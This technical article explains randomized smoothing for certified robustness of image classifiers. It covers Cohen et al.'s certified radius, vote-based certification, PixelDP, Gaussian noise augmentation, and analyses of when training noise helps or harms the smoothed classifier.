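# Gaussian noise augmentation and consistency regularization for training randomized smoothing classifiers

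## Smoothed classifiers and what they require of the network inside

Gaussian noise augmentation and consistency regularization are methods of training a neural network for randomized smoothing, a technique that turns an ordinary classifier into one with a provable guarantee against small changes to its input. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to each of many copies of the input and returns the class that the network predicts most often. The guarantee rests on this majority vote. Noise augmentation adds noisy images to the training data so that the network can classify them. Consistency regularization adds a penalty to the training loss to make the network's predictions agree across noisy copies of the same input.

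Adversarial perturbations are changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice but are chosen to make a network misclassify it. Many defences against them worked only until someone devised a stronger attack, so researchers turned to defences with proofs.

### The smoothed classifier and its certified radius

The base classifier is the ordinary trained network. For an input x it outputs a vector of class probabilities, F(x), and f(x) denotes the class with the highest probability. The smoothed classifier g has no weights of its own. It returns the class that f predicts most often when one adds Gaussian noise to x:

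g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise is drawn independently for each coordinate of the image (each colour channel of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1), with standard deviation σ, the noise level. A noisy copy is the input plus one draw of noise across all coordinates. Only the network's top class for each copy counts towards g, so a prediction made with 51% confidence counts as much as one made with 99%.

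Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee in general use today, which improved on the looser one of an earlier system called PixelDP. Let p_A be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy of x to the most common class, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g returns the same class for every input closer to x than

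R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with probability 0.9. Distance means ℓ2 distance, the square root of the summed squared changes to all coordinates. R is the certified radius, within which no change to the input can alter the prediction of g. A radius of 1.0 allows changing one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, each of a hundred pixels by 25 levels, or each of a thousand by 8.

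Most work uses a simpler form. The runner-up's probability cannot exceed 1 − p_A, and Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) equals −Φ⁻¹(p_A), so substituting 1 − p_A for p_B gives

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

which is positive only if p_A exceeds one half. This gives up some radius when the remaining votes scatter over many classes. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1 the full formula gives 0.38 and the short one 0.13. Cohen and colleagues found such scatter uncommon, because the votes that the top class loses tend to go to a single rival.

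### Why the formula holds

Suppose we know only that the base classifier f returns class A with probability p_A on noisy copies of x. For a perturbation δ, the proof determines how low that probability could fall on noisy copies of x + δ by finding the least favourable classifier consistent with this fact.

Both sets of copies follow Gaussian distributions of the same shape, one centred on x and the other on x + δ. The ratio of the second density to the first grows steadily in the direction of δ and does not change at right angles to it. To satisfy the known fact while making class A as rare as possible around x + δ, one therefore assigns class A to the points where this ratio is lowest, starting from the side that faces away from δ and stopping once the region holds a share p_A of the first Gaussian. The region is a half-space. Its flat boundary lies at right angles to δ, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A)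 from x. (The step from "assign the lowest ratios first" to "no other classifier does worse" is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of hypothesis tests.)

Moving the centre by δ brings it closer to that boundary by ‖δ‖, the length of δ. The probability of class A there is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

and this stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The version with a runner-up adds a second half-space on the far side, whose probability rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ), and the radius is the length of δ at which the two probabilities meet. The number of pixels appears nowhere, since only the component of the noise along δ matters and its standard deviation is σ in any dimension.

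The half-space is a valid base classifier, so the formula gives the true radius for at least one network, and nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes the certificate as the tightest available when one knows only the prediction probability under the noise. The true radius for a particular network may be larger. Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which g makes the same prediction everywhere, yet the formula certifies only an arbitrarily small radius. Anyone who keeps this certificate can get larger radii only by changing σ or p_A.

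### The value of the last few percent

Raising σ is the less promising of the two. The radius is proportional to σ for a fixed p_A, but more noise also hides more of the image, and p_A falls. That leaves p_A, and here the shape of Φ⁻¹ matters a good deal. At σ = 0.5 the short formula gives:

| p_A | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 |

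Raising p_A from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.51 to the radius, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds another 0.52. The slope of the radius with respect to p_A is σ divided by the normal density at Φ⁻¹(p_A), or about 2.5σ at p_A = 0.5, 37σ at 0.99 and nearly 300σ at 0.999. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) report in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that, with the usual number of samples, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76.

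Training must therefore make the correct class the most common prediction on noisy copies of an image, and then eliminate the remaining errors. A network that classifies 90% of the copies correctly is decent by most standards, but its certified radius is little more than half that of a network that classifies 99% correctly.

### Certification by counting votes

Cohen and colleagues estimate p_A by sampling because it cannot be computed exactly for a deep network. They run their procedure, CERTIFY, with n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and a failure probability α = 0.001. It has four steps for each test image.

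1. Draw n₀ noisy copies, run the base classifier on each, and note the most frequent class.
2. Draw n fresh noisy copies and count how many of them, k, the base classifier assigns to that class.
3. From k and n, compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class together with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The procedure uses two separate batches because the class that wins a count has often received extra votes by chance, so a bound computed from the same votes would be biased upward. The first batch can be small because most of the votes usually go to one class. If it picks the wrong class, the bound from the second batch will normally fall below one half, and the procedure abstains.

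Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, the value of p at which a count of k or more has probability only α. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies the same two-batch procedure to image fingerprints, writes it in closed form as the α-quantile of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. With 100,000 copies, using this bound reduces the radius only slightly in the middle of the range. For example, 99,000 votes out of 100,000 give a bound of about 0.989 and, at σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.145, compared with 1.163 if p_A were known to be exactly 0.99. However, processing so many copies takes time. Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, and 110 seconds on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand classes. Predicting the class without certifying it is much faster, taking about 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 copies.

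All n noisy copies have to stay in the count. Some systems discard the copies on which the network is unsure and report the vote among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the radius formula can then fail, because the share of copies that survive the filter varies with the input and the half-space argument does not apply to a ratio whose denominator changes. In the paper's one-dimensional example, with σ = 1 and a filter that keeps only predictions above 90% confidence, the winning class has 57.6% of the surviving votes. The formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the prediction flips at a distance of 0.1. Counting each class's surviving votes as a share of all copies drawn restores a valid certificate.

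### The ceiling on the radius

Sampling also limits how large a radius CERTIFY can return. The best possible outcome is k = n, all votes for one class. A class with true probability p receives all n votes with probability pⁿ, and setting this equal to α gives the lower bound

p_A ≥ α^(1/n)

For α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the bound α^(1/n) is about 0.99993, so the largest certifiable radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), or about 3.81σ. Even a network that returns the same class for every input, and so has an infinite true radius, can be certified only to about 3.81σ.

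The ceiling on the radius rises slowly with the number of noisy copies, from 2.46σ for a thousand to 3.20σ for ten thousand and 4.35σ for a million. Large radii from experiments that use different numbers of copies are therefore not directly comparable. *RRISE* (2026), for instance, still uses this kind of certification as its baseline but runs it with 500 to 10,000 copies, which at α = 0.001 would cap the radius between 2.2σ and 3.2σ.

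### Certified accuracy, clean accuracy and average certified radius

Each certified radius applies to a single image, so Cohen and colleagues describe a whole classifier by its certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 this is the clean accuracy, which is the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unperturbed test images. It differs from the base classifier's accuracy on the same images, which plays no part in certification. The published numbers are approximate because each certificate has a chance of up to α of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction, which by their formula subtracts about one percentage point on a test set of 500 images, but they omit it from their main results.

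Their figures for CIFAR-10, from base classifiers trained with noise at the same σ, are as follows. All accuracies are percentages.

| σ | Ceiling (3.81σ) | Clean accuracy | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 |

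The ceiling explains why certified-accuracy curves slope down gently and then drop abruptly to zero. At σ = 0.25, a quarter of the test images have a certified radius of at least 0.75, but none has a radius of 1.0. The images with the most consistent votes get certified radii at or just below 0.95, whatever their true radii, so the curve drops sharply there. The drop reflects the limit of what 100,000 samples can certify at that noise level, not a failure of the classifier.

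The table also shows the trade-off that σ controls. Low noise gives better accuracy at small radii and high noise gives better accuracy at large ones, so the curves cross and neither classifier is better at every radius. For this reason, *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020), a paper on training networks to maximise the radius directly, adds a single summary number, the average certified radius (ACR). ACR is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified images counted as 0. It also equals the area under the certified-accuracy curve, since an image with radius R counts towards certified accuracy at every radius from 0 up to R. For networks trained by Cohen and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10, Zhai and colleagues report an ACR of 0.416 at σ = 0.25 and 0.491 at σ = 0.50, although clean accuracy drops from 75% to 65%. A higher ACR can thus go with more mistakes on ordinary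 images. Sun and colleagues would abandon the measure because it favours images that are already easy.

### Why a network trained on clean images fails

The guarantee holds for any base classifier, regardless of how it was trained. But it only ensures that the prediction stays the same, and a wrong prediction can be equally stable. For g to be correct with a useful radius, f must assign the image's true label to nearly all noisy copies of it.

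Ordinary training does not prepare a network to classify noisy images. In an image with d coordinates, a draw of Gaussian noise has a length close to σ√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so at σ = 0.5 noisy copies lie about 27.7 away from the original, and hardly any lie closer than 26. The typical distance is more than fourteen times the largest radius CERTIFY can return at this noise level. For an ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 × 224 pixels, the distance at the same σ is about 194. Although the noise density is highest at the clean image, practically no copies land near it. Cohen and colleagues note that natural images and their noisy versions therefore occupy virtually separate regions of the input space once σ is moderately large. A clean training set contains no examples from the noisy region, so the training loss does not constrain the network's predictions there.

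*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) applied smoothing to standard networks trained without noise and compared them with noise-trained networks of the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.25, certified accuracy was 7% for the network trained without noise and 59% for the noise-trained one. After smoothing, the first network's clean accuracy was 10%, equal to random guessing among ten classes, compared with 77% for the second. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.5, the network trained without noise had a certified accuracy of 4%, compared with 52% for the noise-trained one, and a clean accuracy of 12%, compared with 70%. At radii of 1.0 and above, the ImageNet network trained without noise had a certified accuracy of zero.

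## Training on noisy copies of the inputs

The usual remedy is Gaussian augmentation, training the base classifier on noisy copies of the inputs with their original labels. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) introduced smoothing as a defence with a guarantee in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. They trained their system, PixelDP, with noise, and Cohen and colleagues adopted and simplified this training.

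### PixelDP's noise layer

PixelDP takes its guarantee from differential privacy, a framework for publishing results computed from a database without exposing any single record. A computation is differentially private if it contains enough randomness that changing one record barely shifts the distribution of its outputs. Lecuyer and colleagues treat the image as the database and its pixels as the records. A small change to the pixels can then shift the network's average class probabilities only slightly, so the most probable class stays the same if its margin over the others is wide enough.

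The randomness comes from a noise layer, which adds a draw of noise to the output of the layer before it. For ℓ2 attacks the noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/γ)) · ΔL/β

Here L is the size of the attack the network should withstand, and Δ is the largest factor by which the layers before the noise can magnify a change in the image. The constants β and γ limit how far the output distribution may shift. Lecuyer and colleagues set them to 1 and 0.05, which makes σ about 2.54ΔL.

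The noise layer can be applied directly to the image, where Δ is 1, or further inside the network. After one linear layer, Δ is the largest singular value of that layer's weights. Bounds on Δ become looser with each additional layer, so the paper recommends adding the noise early. Its ℓ2 experiments on CIFAR-10 add the noise after the first convolution.

PixelDP uses the network's original loss and optimiser for training and keeps the noise layer switched on. Each training image gets a single draw of noise, and the loss is lower when the network gives the true label a high probability on that draw. PixelDP averages the class probabilities over many draws only at prediction time. Lecuyer and colleagues report that training without noise gave near-zero certified accuracy, even though the guarantee in theory requires noise only at prediction time.

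When noise of a fixed size is added inside the network, gradient descent can make it negligible by enlarging the weights that come before it. That raises Δ and invalidates the guarantee, so PixelDP projects those weights after each gradient step to keep Δ at 1.

To avoid training an ImageNet classifier from scratch, Lecuyer and colleagues put the noise layer into a small autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, and placed it in front of a pretrained Inception-v3 classifier. They fine-tuned the classifier for 20,000 steps with the autoencoder's weights fixed. With L = 0.1, clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 68.3%, and certified accuracy was 59% at a radius of 0.09. With L = 0.3, clean accuracy was 57.7%, and certified accuracy was 40% at a radius of 0.2. These were the first certified results on a dataset of that size, but the radii are small. A radius of 0.09 is equivalent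 to changing one colour value of one pixel by about 23 of its 255 levels.

### What Cohen and colleagues kept and changed

Cohen and colleagues kept PixelDP's central training idea of minimising the ordinary cross-entropy loss on inputs with Gaussian noise, but moved the noise to the image. No trainable weights come before the noise, so Δ is always 1 and the projection step is unnecessary. Any network architecture can be used without other modifications. At prediction time, they count votes instead of averaging probabilities as PixelDP does.

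Their largest change was to the proof. In their notation, PixelDP's guarantee gives the radius

R = max over β of σβ / √(2 ln(1.25(1 + e^β) / (p_A − e^(2β) p_B)))

where β may not exceed 1 or ½ ln(p_A/p_B). For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01 this comes to 0.28, compared with 1.16 from the formula that Cohen and colleagues proved. The limit on β also imposes a ceiling. Even a network that gives every vote to one class gets a radius of only 0.57σ, however many copies one draws.

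PixelDP's results are consistent with that ceiling. With L = 0.1, its noise level is about 0.25, so no radius can exceed about 0.14. On CIFAR-10, the network built for L = 0.3 overtakes the one built for L = 0.1 at that radius. Much of the improvement between the two papers therefore came from a better certificate for similarly trained networks.

### One training step

The following pseudocode gives one step of Gaussian augmentation as Cohen and colleagues use it.

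```
x, y   = next batch of images (pixels from 0 to 1) and labels
x      = random_flip(random_crop(x))
noise  = sigma * standard_normal(shape of x)    # a new draw each time
z      = (x + noise - channel_mean) / channel_std
loss   = average of -log(probability of label y given input z)
update the weights using the gradient of the loss
```

Every image in the batch gets noise, so the network never trains on clean images. This is reasonable because certification runs the base classifier only on noisy images. Each image gets one noisy copy per pass through the data (m = 1), but the noise is redrawn on every pass, so the network trains on many different noisy copies of each image.

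The random crop has to come before the noise. On CIFAR-10, the crop shifts the image by up to four pixels and fills the gap with black. If the noise were added first, the filled strip would have no noise, and the network would train on images unlike those it classifies during certification. Adding noise before a crop that also rescales the image would create a larger mismatch, because interpolation averages neighbouring pixels and so reduces the noise.

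An older result explains part of what the noise does to the network. Take a network with a single output F(x), a target y and the squared error as its loss. For small σ, a Taylor expansion of the average loss over noisy copies gives

E[(F(x + ε) − y)²] ≈ (F(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇F(x)‖² + σ²(F(x) − y)∇²F(x)

The second term on the right penalises steep slopes, so it makes the output change little around each training image. The third term can be negative without limit, which would make it a poor penalty if one used it directly. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that for the purposes of training the added terms reduce to a penalty on first derivatives alone. (Tikhonov regularization is the general name for penalties of this kind.)

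Smoothing needs a flat output so that noise rarely changes the vote. However, the expansion holds only for small noise. At the usual noise levels, noisy copies lie much too far from the clean image for the slope at that image to predict the output, so it is more accurate to think of the network as learning a new set of images.

### Why normalisation must follow the noise

Image classifiers usually work on normalised inputs, computed by subtracting each colour channel's mean over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation. On CIFAR-10 the three standard deviations are 0.2023, 0.1994 and 0.2010, so dividing by them multiplies all distances by about 5. On ImageNet they are close to 0.225, so the factor is about 4.4.

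Suppose someone normalises CIFAR-10 images and then adds noise with σ = 0.5, both in training and in certification. On the original pixel scale, this noise has a standard deviation of only 0.10. The certificate remains valid, but it measures distance in normalised units, so a certified radius of 1.0 covers pixel changes of length at most 0.2. Reporting it as 1.0 on the pixel scale overstates the guarantee by a factor of five. The noise is also weaker than σ = 0.5 in other papers, which makes the accuracies look better than they are.

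If only the training code has the wrong order and certification adds noise to the raw pixels, the radii are correct but certified accuracy is lower. This is because a network trained with noise of 0.10 has to classify images with noise of 0.50.

Cohen and colleagues prevent both errors by making normalisation the first layer of the base classifier. The network then takes raw pixels, so any code that adds noise to its input adds it on the right scale. This doesn't affect the guarantee, because the theorem holds for any f, and fixed processing after the noise counts as part of f. Normalisation was a problem for PixelDP's guarantee because it came before the noise layer and made Δ depend on the image. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore removed it, which raised the accuracy of their undefended networks on the small colour-image datasets.

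To compare smoothing with networks released by other groups, Cohen and colleagues had to make an exception and add the noise after those groups' preprocessing. In one of these comparisons, the images had been divided by 0.225, so the stated σ of 0.6 corresponds to 0.135 on the pixel scale. They warn that the CIFAR-10 radii in some of these comparisons do not match those elsewhere in the paper.

### Networks and training time

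The base classifier is a residual network, with 110 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 layers (ResNet-50) for ImageNet. In a residual network, blocks of layers add their output to their input, which makes very deep networks trainable. Training on both datasets uses random crops and horizontal flips as well as noise. The ImageNet network trains by stochastic gradient descent, with batches of 400 images in the released example, and takes about three days on four NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards.

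Each noise level needs its own network, so Cohen and colleagues trained four for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. Adding noise to the inputs adds almost no training time. In PixelDP, a training step on CIFAR-10 took at most 0.66 seconds with the noise layer and 0.65 without it. Defences that search for an adversarial perturbation at every training step take several times as long, because each search runs the network repeatedly.

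Smoothing has the advantage of working with any architecture. Cohen and colleagues compared it with a certified defence by Wong and colleagues that trains a network to satisfy provable bounds. Smoothing had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii when both methods used the same small residual network, and at every radius when smoothing used the 110-layer network. The comparison slightly favours smoothing, since its certificates hold only with high probability while those of Wong and colleagues are certain.

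### From correct votes to cross-entropy

Smoothing counts votes, whereas the training loss measures probabilities. Cohen and colleagues justify the loss by starting from an objective about votes and replacing it twice. For training images x₁, …, x_N with labels y₁, …, y_N, the objective is to maximise the log-probability that f classifies a noisy copy correctly, summed over the images:

Σ log P(f(xᵢ + ε) = yᵢ) = Σ log E[1{f(xᵢ + ε) = yᵢ}]

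The indicator 1{…} equals 1 if the vote is correct and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the share of correct votes. Gradient descent cannot use this expression directly because a tiny change to the weights almost never flips a given vote, which makes the gradient of the indicator zero nearly everywhere.

The softmax function, which turns a network's raw scores into the probabilities F(x), is a smooth stand-in for picking the top class. Replacing the indicator with the probability of the true label gives

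Σ log E[F_yᵢ(xᵢ + ε)]

Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Therefore

Σ log E[F_yᵢ(xᵢ + ε)] ≥ Σ E[log F_yᵢ(xᵢ + ε)]

The right-hand side is the negative of the cross-entropy loss under Gaussian augmentation. Minimising that loss raises a lower bound on the softmax version of the objective, which approximates the original.

The softmax step is an approximation and gives no bound in either direction. Noisy copies whose true labels get probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 are both correct votes, but their losses are 0.67 and 0.01. Minimizing the loss therefore keeps raising the true label's probability on copies that are already classified correctly. With a thousand classes, the true label may have the highest probability at only 0.1, and the loss of 2.3 is then more than three times that of a copy that is narrowly misclassified with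 a true-label probability of 0.49.

The average loss over an image's noisy copies still limits how many votes can be wrong. A wrong vote means that the true label has a probability of at most one half, so that copy's loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. The share of wrong votes is therefore at most the average loss divided by 0.69. An average loss of 0.01 guarantees that at least 98.5% of the votes are correct, which at σ = 0.5 means a radius of at least 1.09. If the average loss stays above 0.35, this bound no longer guarantees that most votes are correct, so it guarantees no radius.

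The gap in the Jensen step depends on how much the probabilities vary across noisy copies. If all copies give the true label the same probability, the two sides are equal. Suppose 90% of the copies give it 0.99 and the rest give it 0.01. The average probability is 0.892, whose negative logarithm is 0.11, but the average loss is 0.47, almost all of it from the few copies that fail. Training with cross-entropy on noisy copies therefore already favours agreement between them to some extent. Raising a lower bound also need not lead to the weights that maximise the quantity it bounds, so "maximise" overstates what the argument establishes.

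However, the Jensen step puts the logarithm inside the average, so one noisy copy per image gives an unbiased estimate of the loss and its gradient. If the logarithm were outside, the estimate from one copy would be biased, and each training step would need several copies of every image to reduce the bias.

### Why the loss does not target the certified radius

Even if both replacements were exact, the starting objective would still be the logarithm of the probability of a correct vote, and the certified radius is a different function of that probability. The table compares how much each increases as the share of correct votes on an image rises, with the radius computed from the short formula at σ = 0.5.

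| Share of correct votes | Gain in log-probability | Gain in certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.38 |

The logarithm gives the most weight to progress on the worst images. Raising an image from 10% to 20% correct votes improves the objective about 77 times as much as raising one from 99% to 99.9%, even though the first image still has no certified radius for its true class. A network with unlimited capacity could avoid this trade-off by classifying every noisy copy correctly. Real networks make many errors at high noise levels, and the loss then directs much of their capacity to images they will never certify.

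The mismatch between cross-entropy and the certified radius helps early in training. Training for the radius alone would provide no gradient for an image whose correct class is far from a majority among its noisy copies, because a small improvement would leave the radius at zero. Cross-entropy provides a useful gradient from the first step, when the network misclassifies almost everything, so it is a sensible base loss for adding another term.

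Cohen and colleagues suspected that training could be improved and suggested maximising certified accuracy at a chosen radius. Zhai and colleagues later pursued a related aim with MACER, which includes the certified radius in the loss. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) instead introduced an attack on the smoothed classifier and used the resulting adversarial images in training.

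### The ImageNet result of 2019

With this simple training step, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 67%, using σ = 0.25. Both are top-1 accuracies, which count only the network's first choice among the thousand classes, so random guessing would achieve 0.1%. The team certified 500 images, so the margin of error is about four percentage points either way.

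At the time, only smoothing had produced a certified classifier for full-size ImageNet photographs. The radius of 0.5 was also more than five times the 0.09 at which PixelDP had certified 59%. PixelDP's formula could not have certified any image at 0.5 for a network with σ = 0.25, so this result depended on the new proof as well as on the training.

A network can learn from such noisy images partly because the photographs are large. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise but keeps most of the picture's content. Cohen and colleagues use this to show that any smoothed classifier for small images can be turned into one for images twice as wide and high that tolerates twice the noise and certifies twice the radius. The gain is smaller than the doubled radius suggests, because the same visible change also has twice the ℓ2 length when each pixel becomes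 four.

For larger radii they used more noise, reaching 12% at a radius of 3.0 with σ = 1.0. (Their summary table lists σ = 0.5 for the result at a radius of 2.0, which must be an error, since the largest certifiable radius at that noise level is 1.91 and their detailed results list σ = 1.0.) Later the same year, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* reported better certified results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

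## Mismatched training noise and cases where noise training does harm

In their main experiments, Cohen and colleagues trained each base classifier at the noise level they later used to certify it. The guarantee does not require this match, so the training noise σ_train can differ from the certification noise σ. Setting σ_train equal to σ is a sound default, but there is little direct evidence that it is the best choice. On some data, any training noise makes the smoothed classifier less accurate.

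### Too little noise and too much

In an appendix, Cohen and colleagues held the certification noise at 0.50 and varied the training noise. Certified accuracy was highest when the two levels matched. They write that training with less noise than the certification level "seems to be worse" than training with more. They show the results only as a plot.

A mismatch hurts because noisy copies lie at different distances from the original image depending on the noise level. On CIFAR-10, the distance is about 13.9 at 0.25, 27.7 at 0.50 and 55.4 at 1.00, so a network trained at 0.25 or 1.00 gets almost no training examples at the distance of the copies it must classify for certification at 0.50. This predicts harm in both directions, but not that training with too little noise is worse. A plausible reason for the asymmetry is that heavy noise forces a network to rely on large shapes and broad areas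 of colour, which remain visible under lighter noise, while a network trained on light noise can rely on fine detail that heavier noise destroys. The normalisation mistake described earlier errs in the worse direction, since it trains at 0.10 for certification at 0.50.

### A schedule that changes the noise during training

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* departs from matched noise on purpose, for part of the training run. Its certificate works best with a generalized Gaussian, whose density is proportional to

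‖ε‖^(−2k) · exp(−‖ε‖²/(2σ′²)), with σ′ = σ√(d/(d − 2k))

Setting k = 0 gives ordinary Gaussian noise. The adjustment from σ to σ′ keeps the average squared length of the noise the same for every k, but a larger k makes the lengths vary more. A reproduction study, *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2023), used k = 1530 for CIFAR-10, close to the limit of d/2 = 1536. At σ = 0.5, nine in ten ordinary noisy copies lie at a distance of 27.1 to 28.3 from the image. With k = 1530, the range is about 18 to 37.

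Training on this distribution from the start gave poor results, although the paper gives no figures for them. It therefore begins with ordinary Gaussian noise and raises k in stages. In epoch e of a warm-up lasting e₀ epochs, with k₀ as the final value,

k = ⌈k₀ − k₀^(1 − e/e₀)⌉

On CIFAR-10 the warm-up takes 100 of the 150 epochs, and on ImageNet it takes 10,000 steps. For k₀ = 1530, k reaches 796 by epoch 10 and 1491 by epoch 50. The lengths spread out more gradually than k rises. The standard deviation of the squared length, relative to its mean, is 1/√(d/2 − k), which is 3% at the start, 4% at epoch 10, 15% at epoch 50 and 41% at the end.

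The schedule produced smoothed classifiers about as robust under the standard certificate as those from ordinary Gaussian augmentation. Training on CIFAR-10 still ends with 50 epochs of exactly the certification noise. Since σ stays fixed throughout, the result is not evidence for training at a different noise level.

### How smoothing shrinks a class

A smoothed classifier can lose accuracy because of the vote itself or because of what noise training did to the network. A one-dimensional example separates the two. Suppose that class A occupies the interval from −1 to 1, class B occupies the rest of the line, and a network trained without noise has learned this perfectly. The share of noisy copies of x that the network assigns to A is

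Φ((1 − x)/σ) − Φ((−1 − x)/σ)

At σ = 1.0, A's share of the vote is 68% at the centre of the interval, which gives a certified radius of 0.47. The share falls below one half at about ±0.93, so the smoothed classifier assigns the outer edges of A to B. Once σ exceeds 1/Φ⁻¹(0.75), or 1.48, the smoothed classifier returns B everywhere. At σ = 1.5, for example, A's share is only 49.5% even at the centre. The network still classifies every clean input correctly, so smoothing alone causes these errors.

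Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) proved in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that the same thing happens in many dimensions. With two classes, a decision region that fits inside a ball of radius R vanishes once σ exceeds R√(2/d), because most noisy copies of the ball's centre then land outside the ball. A cone-shaped region extends to infinity and cannot vanish, but its tip moves inward by a distance proportional to σ. But smoothing does not move a flat boundary, and Cohen and colleagues show that a smoothed two-class linear classifier is identical to the original.

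Mohapatra and colleagues apply the result for balls to images with pixels from 0 to 1, which fit inside a ball of radius √d/2. If a class's decision region lies within that ball, no input in the class can have a certified radius once σ exceeds about 0.71, whatever the resolution. However, a trained network's decision regions need not lie within the ball. The network that Cohen and colleagues trained at σ = 1.00 still had certified radii for some images, so its regions must reach well beyond the range of valid pixels. Noise training helps extend them, since almost every noisy copy at that level has some pixel values below 0 or above 1.

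### What training noise does to the regions

Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, analyse training noise and certification noise together. They consider two classes and a bounded set of inputs, and assume that training finds the best possible classifier for the noisy data. They measure the smoothed classifier's error on clean inputs and leave certified radii aside. Let h(x) be the probability that a clean input x belongs to class A. In their model, a network trained with noise predicts A at a point z when

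E[h(z + ε)] > ½, where ε is a draw of the training noise

Training thus averages the labels over noise once, and smoothing averages the network's decisions a second time. In the interval example, each step can shrink class A:

| Smoothing noise σ | Training noise σ_train | Interval the network learns | Vote for A at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | none | ±1 | 68% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | ±0.93 | 65% |
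| 1.4 | none | ±1 | 52% |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | ±0.48 | 27% |

With smoothing alone at σ = 1.4, class A still has a narrow majority at the centre of its interval. But training with matched noise halves the interval that the network learns for A, so the smoothed classifier no longer predicts A.

Pal and Sulam prove a version of this in any number of dimensions. They assume that the noise is uniform and that the regions of class A are balls, which lie further apart than either the training noise or the smoothing noise can reach. Then any amount of training noise increases the error of the smoothed classifier. They call the distance between separate regions of a class the interference distance.

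When the regions lie close together, noise training can help. Suppose the points between −0.1 and 0.1 now belong to B, so A consists of two pieces with a narrow gap. At σ = 1.4, a network trained on clean data gives A only 47% of the votes at the centre, and the smoothed classifier never predicts A. With σ_train = 0.2, the network learns to assign the gap to A, because A makes up 62% of the noise-weighted labels around the gap's centre. A's outer edges barely move. A then gets 52% of the votes at the centre, so the smoothed classifier predicts A again, but it makes errors inside the gap. With σ_train = 1.4, the network would not predict A anywhere, even before smoothing. The best training noise for this data is therefore above zero and well below σ. Pal and Sulam build a similar example with uniform noise, in which the benefit disappears once the gap is wider than half the width of the training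 noise.

They also derive an upper bound on the extra error for any bounded data. The bound increases with both kinds of noise, so it is lowest without training noise, and they conclude that nobody can expect a benefit from training noise without further assumptions about the data. However, a rising upper bound does not show that the error itself rises, and for images the bound is uninformative. It takes balls that fit inside a class region, shrinks their radii by at least the median length of the smoothing noise, and counts only the inputs still inside them. No ball inside the range of valid pixels has a radius above 0.5, whereas the median noise length on CIFAR-10 is already about 6.7 at σ = 0.12, so no inputs are counted and the bound allows an error of 100%.

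### Where the inputs lie

The model is also limited on real data because it weights the labels around a noisy point by the noise density alone, which is generally correct only if inputs are spread evenly over the space. Otherwise, the best classifier also accounts for the density of inputs, since a noisy point is more likely to have come from a crowded region than a sparse one.

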